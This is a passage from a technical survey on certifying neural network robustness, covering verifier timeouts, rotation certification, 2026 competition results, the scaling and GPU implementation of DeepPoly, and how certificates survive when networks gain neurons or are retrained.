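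Branch and bound is complete in principle, but it sometimes runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN timed out in 2,994 of 60,000 cases, or about 5%, across all six networks in the certified-training benchmark, including the two discussed earlier. For the standard-width CIFAR-10 networks, timeouts were less common at the larger ε, with 1.34% of cases at ε = 8/255 and 6.58% at ε = 2/255. Each network was trained for its own ε, so training evidently affects the difficulty too.

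### Splitting the input: rotated images

A verifier can also narrow the ranges of neurons by splitting the input region. This works poorly for a box around a 784-pixel image, because halving every pixel's range would create 2^784 parts. A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so a verifier can divide the range of angles finely.

Singh and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove that a small MNIST network recognises one image of a 3 at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. They divided the 110 degrees into 220 batches of half a degree. They divided each batch into 300 intervals, bounded every pixel over each interval, and took the smallest box containing all 300 results. They ran DeepPoly once on each of the 220 boxes. The table shows this proof and three attempts that failed.

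| Batches | Intervals per batch | Time to bound the pixels | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The second attempt bounded the pixels accurately but failed because a single box around all the rotated images also contains many images that are not rotations of the 3. The third used smaller boxes but bounded the pixels too loosely. The successful proof needed both kinds of division and took about eight minutes. Running DeepPoly on all 66,000 intervals separately, at about 1.5 seconds each, would have taken more than a day.

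The verifier wastes time on parts that are too large to prove, and needs too many runs if the parts are too small. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, studied how to choose the size for changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, using a GPU version of DeepPoly as the verifier. They found that for large networks or regions, the time to verify a part of width d grows roughly like e^(cd), where c depends on the case. The width verified per second is then proportional to d·e^(−cd), which is greatest at d = 1/c, so the largest part that the verifier can prove is not always the best choice.

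The tool VeeP estimates such curves from earlier runs and uses them to choose the next part. With a limit of 90 minutes, it verified on average 96% of the largest range that could be certified, in 29 minutes. Repeated halving reached 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting into equal parts reached 73% in 62 minutes.

A different improvement is to describe the rotated images more accurately than a box can. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, which bounds each pixel from above and below by a linear function of the angle. These bounds preserve the fact that all pixels rotate together. For the lower bound, the method works as follows:

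1. It computes the pixel's value at a few sampled angles and finds the best line that lies below all the samples. The best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up, so Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn and computes the best slope from a formula.
2. It computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
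3. It divides the angle range, of width w, into N equal pieces and computes the gap at the middle of each. Within a piece, the gap can fall by at most Lw/(2N) from its value in the middle. If this means that the line might cross the pixel's curve, Super-DeepG lowers the line by enough to prevent it.

The linear bounds become an extra first layer of the network, and CROWN or CROWN-IBP then bounds the network's output. An earlier method, DeepG, computes the same kind of bounds with a linear-programming solver and an iterative search. Super-DeepG replaces both with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels in parallel.

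For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, divided into one-degree parts, both methods certified all 98 MNIST images that the network classified correctly, out of 100 tested. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. Part of this 526-fold difference comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65% of images, with DeepG taking 2,390 seconds per image and Super-DeepG 7.6. Super-DeepG also certified scaling, shearing and translation. Unlike the 2019 proof, these certificates do not cover additional changes to individual pixels.

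In the MNIST experiments, finer splitting was faster and more effective than tighter bounds. With six-degree parts, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images, while PWL, which uses more precise shapes and an integer-programming solver, certified 91% in 28.3 seconds per image. With one-degree parts, Super-DeepG certified 98% in 0.40 seconds. But splitting cannot always make up for loose bounds. FGV, a fast interval-based method, certified only 23% of the CIFAR-10 images even with parts of two millionths of a degree. On networks trained specifically for FGV, FGV and Super-DeepG certified similar shares of images, and FGV was much faster on MNIST.

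Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Super-DeepG does not yet support these networks because it handles only classification.

### The leading verifiers in 2026

The best verifiers now combine several of these remedies. The 2026 contest gave the best tool on each benchmark 100 points. Its main part had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score there was 2,400. The table lists the top four tools and, for comparison, SuperSimple, which came ninth.

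| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the year before, the best tools compute linear bounds on graphics processors and use them inside branch and bound. PyRAT uses zonotopes instead of DeepPoly-style bounds, and splits either inputs or neurons. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers to learn from failed combinations of cases and avoid them later.

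Vibecheck, a new tool, came a close second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines optimised slopes, zonotopes, integer programming, and branch and bound. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and finally α-CROWN, but never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that the more elaborate methods matter most for proving robustness. But the comparison exaggerates their advantage, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers counted it as taking part in only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

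## Measured precision, running time and network size

The refinements above take longer than a single pass of DeepPoly. The network's size, layout and training affect how often that pass is enough and how long it takes.

### The 2019 experiments

In 2019, Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on eight network designs for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. The smallest had 610 hidden units and the largest, a convolutional network for MNIST, had 88,500. The researchers took the correctly classified images among the first 100 in each test set and measured the share that each verifier could prove robust.

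The first experiment compared four verifiers on a single processor thread, using the smallest MNIST network and six values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved robustness most often. DeepZ and Fast-Lin were equally precise, though DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster, and AI2 was the slowest and least precise. The remaining experiments compared DeepPoly only with DeepZ. The table shows results for fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer.

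| Dataset | Hidden layers and units | ε | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 layers, 1,810 ReLUs | 0.01 | 69% | 46% |
| MNIST | 4 layers, 4,106 ReLUs | 0.01 | 79% | 58% |
| MNIST | 6 layers, 3,010 sigmoids | 0.03 | 80% | 23% |
| MNIST | 6 layers, 3,010 tanh units | 0.015 | 94% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 layers, 610 ReLUs | 0.001 | 65% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 layers, 1,810 ReLUs | 0.001 | 53% | 33% |
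| CIFAR-10 | 7 layers, 7,178 ReLUs | 0.001 | 84% | 64% |

DeepPoly was also faster on all of these networks, by up to four times on the nine-layer MNIST network and up to seven times on the smallest CIFAR-10 network. It is more precise partly because it computes narrower ranges for the hidden neurons. On the two MNIST networks where Singh and colleagues counted unstable neurons, DeepPoly left fewer than DeepZ did.

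The gap between DeepPoly and DeepZ depends on ε. On the sigmoid network, DeepZ's rate drops sharply from ε = 0.02, so a comparison at 0.03 is especially favorable to DeepPoly. The CIFAR-10 perturbations are also very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of one step.

The results for large convolutional networks were much closer:

| Network | ε | DeepPoly | DeepZ | DeepPoly time | DeepZ time |
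|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 50 s | 5 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.2 | 78% | 79% | 61 s | 7 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 43% | 37% | 88 s | 17 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 400 s | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units | 0.006 | 52% | 50% | 322 s | 39 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units | 0.008 | 40% | 33% | 331 s | 46 s |

In Singh and colleagues' results, DeepZ was sometimes more precise than DeepPoly, although they write that DeepPoly was "always more precise" than its competitors. DeepZ proved slightly more on the 34,688-unit network at ε = 0.2 and on a smaller convolutional MNIST network for values of ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.12 on the smaller network, DeepZ proved only 53% and DeepPoly 70%. DeepZ can prove more because its lower line can give a better margin bound even when it doesn't enclose a smaller area, as the one-input example showed.

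DeepPoly took three to ten times as long as DeepZ on these networks. Singh and colleagues attribute this to DeepZ's representation making better use of the many zero coefficients in convolutional layers. DeepZ also works forwards, combining the stored expressions of the few neurons in each window, whereas DeepPoly works backwards through all the earlier layers, with the window widening at each convolution.

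### The effect of training

The convolutional networks could tolerate such large values of ε partly because of how they were trained. The networks in the second table were trained with DiffAI, a method by Mirman and colleagues that uses abstract interpretation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how such certified training differs from adversarial training.

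Adversarial training searches the perturbation region for an input with a high loss and trains the network on it. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds can be too low. Certified training instead uses a fast verifier to compute lower bounds on the margins, and derives from them a loss that is at least as high as the true worst case. Reducing this loss makes the network easier to verify as well as more robust. Many methods combine the two. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

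α · (certified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss),

where the certified loss comes from interval propagation and α sets the balance.

In the 2019 experiments, Singh and colleagues compared three versions of a small convolutional network for each dataset, one trained normally, one with PGD and one with DiffAI. Both verifiers proved the most properties on the DiffAI version and the fewest on the normally trained one. On MNIST, DeepPoly ran up to twice as fast on the DiffAI version as on the other two.

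Kaulen and colleagues note that networks from certified training generally perform far worse on unperturbed inputs than ordinary networks do. The 2019 percentages do not show this loss of accuracy because they leave out misclassified images.

Training can change which verifier proves more queries. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) ran DeepZ and interval propagation on 750,000 queries per network, generated from ten images. Each query let a chosen set of pixels take any value. The table gives the share of queries that each method proved on three CIFAR-10 networks.

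| Training | DeepZ | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 13.0% |
| PGD | 58.1% | 14.4% |
| Certified defence against patches | 97.6% | 98.9% |

Intervals proved slightly more queries than DeepZ on the last network, which can happen because interval propagation keeps every ReLU output at or above zero, while DeepZ's lower line allows negative values. Certified training did not always help. On MNIST, DeepZ proved 96.5% of the queries for the ordinary network and 92.4% for the corresponding network with the patch defence. The networks also differed in size, so training may not account for all of these differences.

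### How the work grows

To estimate the running time of back-substitution, suppose a network has n inputs and n neurons in each affine layer. A bound on one neuron is a row of up to n coefficients. Substituting back through one affine layer multiplies this row by an n × n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications. A ReLU layer adds about n more.

A neuron in layer i needs i − 1 of these matrix steps, so a neuron near the output takes about n²L multiplications. For all n neurons in all L layers, the total is

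n³ · (0 + 1 + … + (L − 1)) = n³L(L − 1)/2,

and computing upper as well as lower bounds doubles it. The work therefore grows as n³L². Doubling the width multiplies it by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four.

For a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly needs 576 million multiplications. Interval propagation needs 720,000, or 800 times fewer, because it uses each of the 360,000 weights only twice. Running time also depends on the number of inputs, because every full substitution ends at the input layer. Singh and colleagues found that the nine-layer network took longer to analyse on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, than on MNIST, where it has 784.

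Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can bound many of them at once. This shortens the running time, but the coefficients must fit in memory.

The first two convolutional layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network for photographs, have 3,211,264 neurons each. A full matrix of coefficients between them would have about 10^13 entries and take 41 terabytes of memory at four bytes per entry. Each neuron in the second layer depends on only 576 values from the first, a 3 × 3 window across 64 channels, so storing only the coefficients for those values reduces this to 7.4 gigabytes.

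The convolution has only 36,864 weights, because it applies the same ones at every position. But back-substitution multiplies these weights by the slopes of the ReLU bounds, which vary from position to position, so the verifier has to store the products for each position separately. It also needs separate matrices for the lower and upper bounds. Each further convolution of this kind widens the window, first to 5 × 5 and then to 7 × 7.

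### GPUPoly and the interval shortcut

GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, skips back-substitution where interval bounds already determine the sign of a ReLU's input. They report that it is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster on most networks. On networks trained with PGD, however, it takes as long as DeepPoly.

Avaljot Singh and colleagues (2026) later found that this shortcut depends strongly on training. They ran GPUPoly with and without the shortcut on two versions of ResNet18, a residual network with 558,080 neurons.

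| Training | ε | Without shortcut | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAI | 0.001 | 97.2 s | 0.22 s |
| PGD | 0.00004 | 99.3 s | 36.3 s |

The shortcut made the analysis about 450 times faster on the DiffAI version but less than three times faster on the PGD version, even though the perturbation region was much smaller there. This is probably because certified training keeps the intervals narrow, so they determine the signs of far more ReLU inputs.

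### Scepter

Avaljot Singh and colleagues made these measurements to evaluate Scepter, a system they presented in November 2026. Scepter builds on Neuton, the system from *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*. Neuton turns a written description of a verifier into operations on whole layers, and stores only the blocks of coefficients that can be nonzero. But during every analysis, it recomputes which blocks to multiply and how to store the results. The main processor does this work while the graphics processor is idle.

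Scepter makes most of these decisions once, before the analysis starts. Suppose a network has a convolution with windows of three neurons, then a ReLU layer, then another such convolution. An output neuron's bound involves three neurons in the ReLU layer and, after substitution, five inputs. The positions of these coefficients follow from the architecture alone, whatever the weights and the perturbation region are. Scepter therefore proceeds as follows:

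1. It traces the whole back-substitution using only the positions and storage formats of the coefficients.
2. It records the numerical operations that each step will need.
3. It compiles these operations into a program for that architecture, which then runs with the actual weights and input bounds.

Scepter substitutes even for coefficients that could be nonzero but are zero for the particular weights, which adds some work but does not change the bounds. To save memory, it can process neurons in groups, keeping each group's final bounds and discarding its intermediate coefficients before starting the next.

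Engineers can reuse the compiled program after retraining if the architecture stays the same. If they add neurons, the layer sizes change and Scepter has to generate a new program.

The experiments covered 44 networks and used an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many times faster Scepter ran DeepPoly than other software did. Each figure is a geometric mean over the networks that both systems completed.

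| Compared with | Processor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | Graphics | 5.69 |
| GPUPoly, without its shortcut | Graphics | 6.57 |
| Neuton | Graphics | 30.7 |
| auto_LiRPA | Ordinary | 2.04 |
| ERAN | Ordinary | 87.4 |

These averages mostly reflect small networks, since 28 of the 44 have fewer than 10,000 neurons. On networks with 100,000 to 1 million neurons, Scepter's speed-up over auto_LiRPA was only 1.95 times, while its speed-up over GPUPoly rose to 9.32 times. When both systems used the interval shortcut, Scepter was 3.54 times faster than GPUPoly overall. GPUPoly and ERAN also round outward to keep their bounds valid, which takes extra time. The proof that Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program assumes exact arithmetic.

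Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50 (2.94 million neurons) in 190 seconds per image and on VGG-16 (13.6 million neurons) in 909 seconds. No other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison completed either network within the memory and the limit of 1,000 seconds per run, except that GPUPoly completed ResNet50 in 664 seconds when it used its shortcut. Without the shortcut, the largest network that any of them completed was ResNet34 (968,000 neurons), which took GPUPoly 492 seconds and Scepter 45 seconds.

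### Running times of different methods

Because Scepter can run several methods, its measurements allow a comparison within one system. The table gives the time per image in milliseconds.

| Network | Neurons | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer, MNIST | 1,610 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 21.6 | 16.1 |
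| ResNet18, DiffAI | 558,080 | 79 | 86 | 20,745 | 8,017 |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 117 | 132 | Not completed | 45,465 |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 129 | 156 | Not completed | 189,889 |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2,381 | 2,396 | Not completed | 908,540 |

DeepPoly took about seven times as long as intervals on the smallest of these networks and almost 1,500 times as long on ResNet50. CROWN-IBP, which back-substitutes only from the outputs, took only slightly longer than intervals on the largest networks.

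DeepZ is now faster than DeepPoly on the fully connected network but slower on the larger convolutional and residual ones, the reverse of what the 2019 experiments found. Their relative speed evidently depends on the implementation as well as the method. DeepZ adds a noise term for each unstable neuron, so its expressions grow as the analysis moves through a large network.

DeepPoly's running time relative to other methods also depends on the queries. In August 2026, Das and colleagues reported that DeepPoly was 8.08 times slower than DeepZ and 9.54 times slower than intervals on 750,000 queries for one fully connected MNIST network. DeepZ took about 80 minutes, so DeepPoly would need more than ten hours, and they left it out of the rest of their study. The difference is probably large because only some of the pixels vary in each query, so DeepZ starts with few noise terms, while DeepPoly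 still has to trace every hidden neuron back through the network.

### Completed analyses and proved properties

An analysis can finish computing its bounds and still prove nothing, because the bounds may be too loose. Avaljot Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" ResNet50 and VGG-16, but their benchmark on the 44 networks measures running time and memory, not the share of images proved robust. The benchmark therefore shows that DeepPoly can run on networks of this size, but not how often it proves an image robust.

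The perturbations in these two runs were also tiny, with ε at 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, even the larger value is about one fiftieth of a step. The region would then contain no other image in the usual 8-bit format, so a proof would provide little information about visible changes.

The reported proofs come from a separate experiment on control systems, which combined DeepPoly with input splitting. One set of 80 problems concerned the stability of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. Scepter solved each of them within 19 seconds, while auto_LiRPA, using the same splitting procedure, solved 12 within its 25-second limit. Scepter proved the other 68 properties by checking more parts of the input region in the time available, at a median rate of 6.27 million per second.

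Speed made less difference on a second set of 36 problems, about safety certificates for nine control systems. Scepter proved 15 properties and auto_LiRPA proved 14, and both found counterexamples to another 18. Scepter ran out of time on the remaining three.

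## Adding neurons to a certified network

When engineers retrain a certified network, how much of the old proof they can keep depends on which weights change and how they connect any added neurons.

### Why engineers add neurons

Suppose a network recognises the digits 0 and 1, and engineers want it to recognise 2 and 3 as well. If they train it only on images of 2 and 3, it will probably stop recognising 0 and 1. Training moves the weights towards values that suit the new data, and usually away from those that suited the old data. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that early researchers expected this effect to be mild, but experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic losses even after little new training. Training on old and new data together helps, but it takes more computation, and the engineers may no longer have the old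 data.

Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, argue that each task then leaves fewer weights free to learn the next, so a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. New neurons add weights that the penalty doesn't constrain. Their method adds neurons to a layer only when its existing neurons already produce nearly independent signals and most of its weights matter for earlier tasks. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of networks whose size was chosen for the whole series of tasks, while using 10–20% fewer parameters.

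### The usual wiring

The usual way to connect the new neurons comes from *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz et al., 2016). For each new task, this method adds a column of neurons alongside the existing network and freezes all the old weights, so training no longer changes them. The new neurons receive the outputs of old neurons in the previous layer, so they can use what the network has already learned, but no old neuron receives input from a new one.

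In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) apply this wiring to networks certified with DeepPoly. In one example, a network for the digits 0 and 1 has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. To add the digits 2 and 3, they add ten neurons to each hidden layer and two output scores.

Let h be the outputs of the old neurons in one layer and g the outputs of the new ones. The next affine layer then computes

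old neurons: Wh + d
new neurons: Uh + Vg + e,

where d and e are biases. The full weight matrix has four blocks:

| | From old neurons | From new neurons |
|---|---|---|
| To old neurons | W | 0 |
| To new neurons | U | V |

W contains the old weights, and U and V contain the new ones. In the digit example, each block between two hidden layers is 10 × 10, so 100 of the 400 entries are always zero. The first hidden layer has no zero block because old and new neurons both take the image as input.

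With this wiring, a third column reads from two earlier columns, a fourth from three, and so on, so the number of weights grows faster than the number of tasks. Rusu and colleagues limited this growth with small adapter layers and found that the network used only a fraction of the added capacity. Raghunathan and colleagues also point out that old tasks cannot benefit from what the new neurons learn.

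### Which bounds survive

With the old weights frozen and the upper-right block at zero, every old neuron keeps exactly the bounds DeepPoly gave it before.

No old neuron depends on a new one, so DeepPoly can process all the old assignments first, in their original order, and then the new ones. It analyzes the old assignments exactly as it did in the old network, then adds bounds for the new neurons. Singh and colleagues note in their proofs that each transformer preserves the bounds of existing variables, so the old neurons' bounds do not change.

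The margins between old classes also keep their bounds, because they contain only old neurons. This holds whatever values training gives to U, V and e.

However, each new class adds a margin that the old certificate does not cover. If k is the correct label, the old certificate proves that class k beats every other old class throughout the perturbation region. It does not cover the new classes' scores, so it now proves only that the predicted label is k or one of the new classes. In the digit example, Pham and Sun have certificates for 25 samples. Each sample now has two more margins, so there are 50 new margins to prove.

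These margins matter only if the network has to choose between old and new classes, which van de Ven and colleagues call class-incremental learning. In task-incremental learning, the network is given the task, so it might choose only between 0 and 1, or only between 2 and 3. The old certificates then still prove the label for the old task. Progressive networks work this way, since someone has to specify the task for the network to use the right column.

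### A third class for the twelve-neuron network

The twelve-neuron network from earlier has two classes, and DeepPoly proved that the first one wins for all x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Now add one neuron to each hidden layer and a third score:

q₁ = max(0, x₁)
q₂ = max(0, x₅ + q₁)
y₃ = q₂ + b.

The old neuron x₅ feeds into the new neuron q₂, but neither q₁ nor q₂ feeds into any old neuron. The old margin, x₁₁ − x₁₂, therefore stays between 1 and 4. The new margin is x₁₁ − y₃, and the bias b determines whether it is positive.

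Its true minimum is easy to find. Since x₉ = x₅ + x₆ and q₂ = x₅ + q₁, the margin equals

x₆ + x₁₀ − q₁ + 1 − b.

The sum x₆ + x₁₀ is the larger of x₅ and x₆, which is max(0, x₁ + |x₂|). This is at least q₁ = max(0, x₁), and the two are equal when x₂ = 0, so the minimum is 1 − b.

DeepPoly gets a lower number. The input of q₁ lies in [−1, 1], so its bounds are 0 ≤ q₁ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5. The input of q₂ is never negative, so DeepPoly records q₂ = x₅ + q₁ without loss. Back-substitution then gives

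x₁₁ − y₃ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 − q₂ − b
≥ (x₅ + x₆) + 0 + 1 − (x₅ + q₁) − b
= x₆ − q₁ + 1 − b
≥ 0 − (0.5x₁ + 0.5) + 1 − b
= 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − b ≥ −b.

DeepPoly therefore proves robustness if b < 0. If 0 ≤ b < 1, the network is robust but DeepPoly cannot prove it. If b ≥ 1, the network is not robust.

| b | True minimum of the new margin | DeepPoly's lower bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | Robust and proved |
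| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Robust but not proved |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | Not robust |

With b = 2, the network mislabels even the unperturbed sample (0, 0). The three scores there are 1, 0 and 2, so the network picks the third class, although every bound in the old certificate is still correct.

With b = 0.5, a more precise verifier can find the proof. Giving x₅, x₆ and x₁₀ lower lines of slope 0.5 raises the bound from −b to 0.5 − b, which is 0 here, so the proof still narrowly fails. Splitting the region at x₁ = 0 and optimising the slopes in each half raises the bound to the true minimum, 0.5.

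Real training can have an effect similar to that of a large b, because a classifier tends to favour the new classes when most of the training examples belong to them. *AccentCL* (2026), a method for recognising speakers' accents, therefore discourages the network from labelling old accents as the new one. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports a strong bias towards recent classes in the last layer, and finds that freezing the weights of classes absent from the current data removes much of it. Neither remedy guarantees that a new score stays below the old ones throughout a perturbation region, so the new margins still need a proof.

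### When new neurons feed old ones

If training adds a connection of weight w from q₂ to the old score x₁₁, the old margin becomes x₉ + 1 + wq₂. With w = −0.5, rerunning DeepPoly gives a lower bound of 0.5, down from 1, which still proves that the first class beats the second. With w = −2, the margin at (1, 1) is 2 + 1 − 6 = −3, so the second class beats the first there. The old certificate contains no information about w, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

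Some methods need connections from new neurons to old ones. Raghunathan and colleagues study tasks that share a set of labels but have different kinds of inputs. Their network gets no new output scores, so new neurons can affect the label only through old ones. They set the weights on these connections to zero at first, which leaves the network's function and DeepPoly's bounds for the old neurons unchanged. Once training moves the weights away from zero, the old margins need a new proof.

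In other methods, the output scores are the only old part of the network that new neurons feed. *Grow, Assess, Compress* (Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) freezes the old hidden layers while training a new set alongside them. One classifier reads the outputs of both sets and computes all the scores. The old hidden neurons keep their bounds during this stage, but the margins between old classes do not. By contrast, *TAAM* (2026), a method for data arranged as graphs, copies the old classes' weights into the larger classifier and freezes them.

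### When old weights move

Pham and Sun argue that old neurons may represent outdated features and need light tuning, so their training procedure penalises changes to old weights but still allows them. The changed weights then affect the old margins, but the new neurons no longer do.

Changing a weight can change only the bounds of the neuron it enters and of the neurons that depend on that neuron. For example, raising the weight of x₅ in x₇ from 1 to 1.1 raises DeepPoly's upper bound for x₇ from 3 to 3.2. The bounds of x₃ to x₆, x₈, x₁₀ and x₁₂ stay the same, while those of x₇, x₉, x₁₁ and the margins need to be recalculated. In this example, the old margin still has a lower bound of 1.

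The stored range for x₇, [0, 3], is also still correct, because the true maximum has risen only from 2 to 2.2. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, use this slack to avoid re-verifying the whole network. They keep each layer's set of allowed values from the old proof, then check that each layer of the new network maps the previous layer's set into its own. If every check succeeds and the last layer produces only safe outputs, the property holds for the new network. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel.

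A single-layer check can fail on DeepPoly's intervals even when the weights have not changed. In the twelve-neuron network, the stored ranges of x₅ and x₆ allow x₇ to reach 4, which is outside its stored range of [0, 3]. DeepPoly obtained the limit of 3 by back-substitution, which a single-layer check does not use. Cheng and Yan also allow a check to span several layers. An exact solver that starts from the inputs would find that the new maximum of x₇ is 2.2 and accept the stored range.

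### Splitting a neuron into identical copies

In one case, all the bounds still hold even though new neurons feed old ones. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) enlarges a trained network by replacing a neuron with two copies. Both copies keep the neuron's incoming weights, and each has outgoing weights half as large. The larger network computes the same function as the original, so training can continue instead of starting again.

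For example, replace x₅ with copies x₅ₐ and x₅ᵦ. Then

x₇ = 0.5x₅ₐ + 0.5x₅ᵦ + x₆
x₈ = 0.5x₅ₐ + 0.5x₅ᵦ − x₆.

The two copies always have the same value, so x₇ and x₈ do not change. DeepPoly's bounds do not change either. The copies have the same input range, so they get the same lower line L and upper line U. Where back-substitution had a term a·x₅, it now has a/2 times each copy. Both coefficients have the same sign as a, so DeepPoly replaces both copies with the same line, and the two halves add up to aL or aU as before. For example, the upper bound of x₇ is still 3.

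The even split matters for the bounds, though not for the function. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves that a network widened with copies computes the same function exactly when each neuron's weights on the copies add up to its original weight. This allows x₇ to use weights of 2 and −1:

x₇ = 2x₅ₐ − x₅ᵦ + x₆.

But DeepPoly now replaces x₅ₐ with its lower line and x₅ᵦ with its upper line. The range of x₇ widens from [0, 3] to [−2, 5], so its ReLU becomes unstable. The lower bound of the old margin falls from 1 to −1, so DeepPoly can no longer prove the network robust, although the network's outputs have not changed.

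Even with positive weights, the bound can loosen if different neurons take input from different copies. In the three-class network, suppose x₇ and x₈ take input only from x₅ₐ, and q₂ only from x₅ᵦ. The two copies no longer cancel in the new margin, because DeepPoly treats them as separate neurons. The lower bound falls from −b to −2 − b, so the proof for b = −1 fails.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Halving a weight normally causes no rounding error in binary floating-point arithmetic, but dividing it among three copies can. The extra terms may also change how the computer rounds a sum.

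Further training also ends the equivalence. Identical copies that receive identical updates stay identical, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to the copied weights unless the training itself treats the copies differently. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) does the same with language models. The noisy network only approximates the original function, so its margins need a new proof.

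*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026) instead freezes the original neurons and trains only the copies. In a language model with a billion parameters, this kept accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test within about two percentage points of its original level, while ordinary fine-tuning on some tasks reduced it almost to zero. But the trained copies still feed the old network's later layers, so its robustness proofs would not carry over.

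### What to verify again

The table lists what each change requires, assuming that the network chooses among all its classes and that nothing else changes.

| Change | Old hidden neurons | Margins between old classes | Margins over new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neurons that feed only new ones | Keep bounds | Keep proofs | Prove each one |
| Add neurons that also feed old output scores | Keep bounds | Prove again if affected | Prove each one |
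| Add neurons that also feed old hidden neurons | Recompute those neurons and all that depend on them | Prove again if affected | Prove each one |
| Change old weights | Recompute the changed neurons and all that depend on them | Prove again if affected | Prove again if affected |
| Split neurons evenly, without noise | Keep bounds | Keep proofs | None added |
| Add noise to the copies or train them | Recompute all that depend on the copies | Prove again if affected | None added |

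In the first case, the verifier can reuse much of its earlier work. Pham and Sun store each certificate as concrete bounds for every old neuron. These bounds alone may be too loose to prove a new margin. In the three-class example, x₉ and q₂ both have the range [0, 3], and x₁₀ has the range [0, 2]. Combining these ranges gives a lower bound of −2 − b. When b = −1, this bound is −1, which is too low to prove this case, although DeepPoly proves it.

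But the verifier can rebuild the symbolic bounds from the stored numbers, because each ReLU's two lines depend only on the range of its input. With the old weights frozen, it can recover the old part of the analysis without repeating any back-substitution. For each certificate in the digit example, it has to bound only the 30 new hidden neurons and 2 new margins, instead of 60 hidden neurons and 3 margins.

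## Retraining under certificates step by step

Pham and Sun presented certified continual learning at the software-testing conference ISSTA in September 2024. Freezing the old weights preserves the old neurons' bounds, but their method lets those weights change, so it must protect the old proofs another way. It stores the bounds from each proof and uses them to guide the retraining, then to check whether the property still holds. Guiding the retraining requires only that the bounds were true of the old network. The check also requires that each layer's bounds follow from the previous layer's, and DeepPoly's often do not.

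### The interval certificate

Count each affine layer and each ReLU layer as one step, and let f₁, …, fₙ be the steps of a network. Pham and Sun define a certificate for a property as a list of constraints φ₀, φ₁, …, φₙ. The first describes the inputs that the property covers, and φₜ limits the values after step t. The list must meet two conditions:

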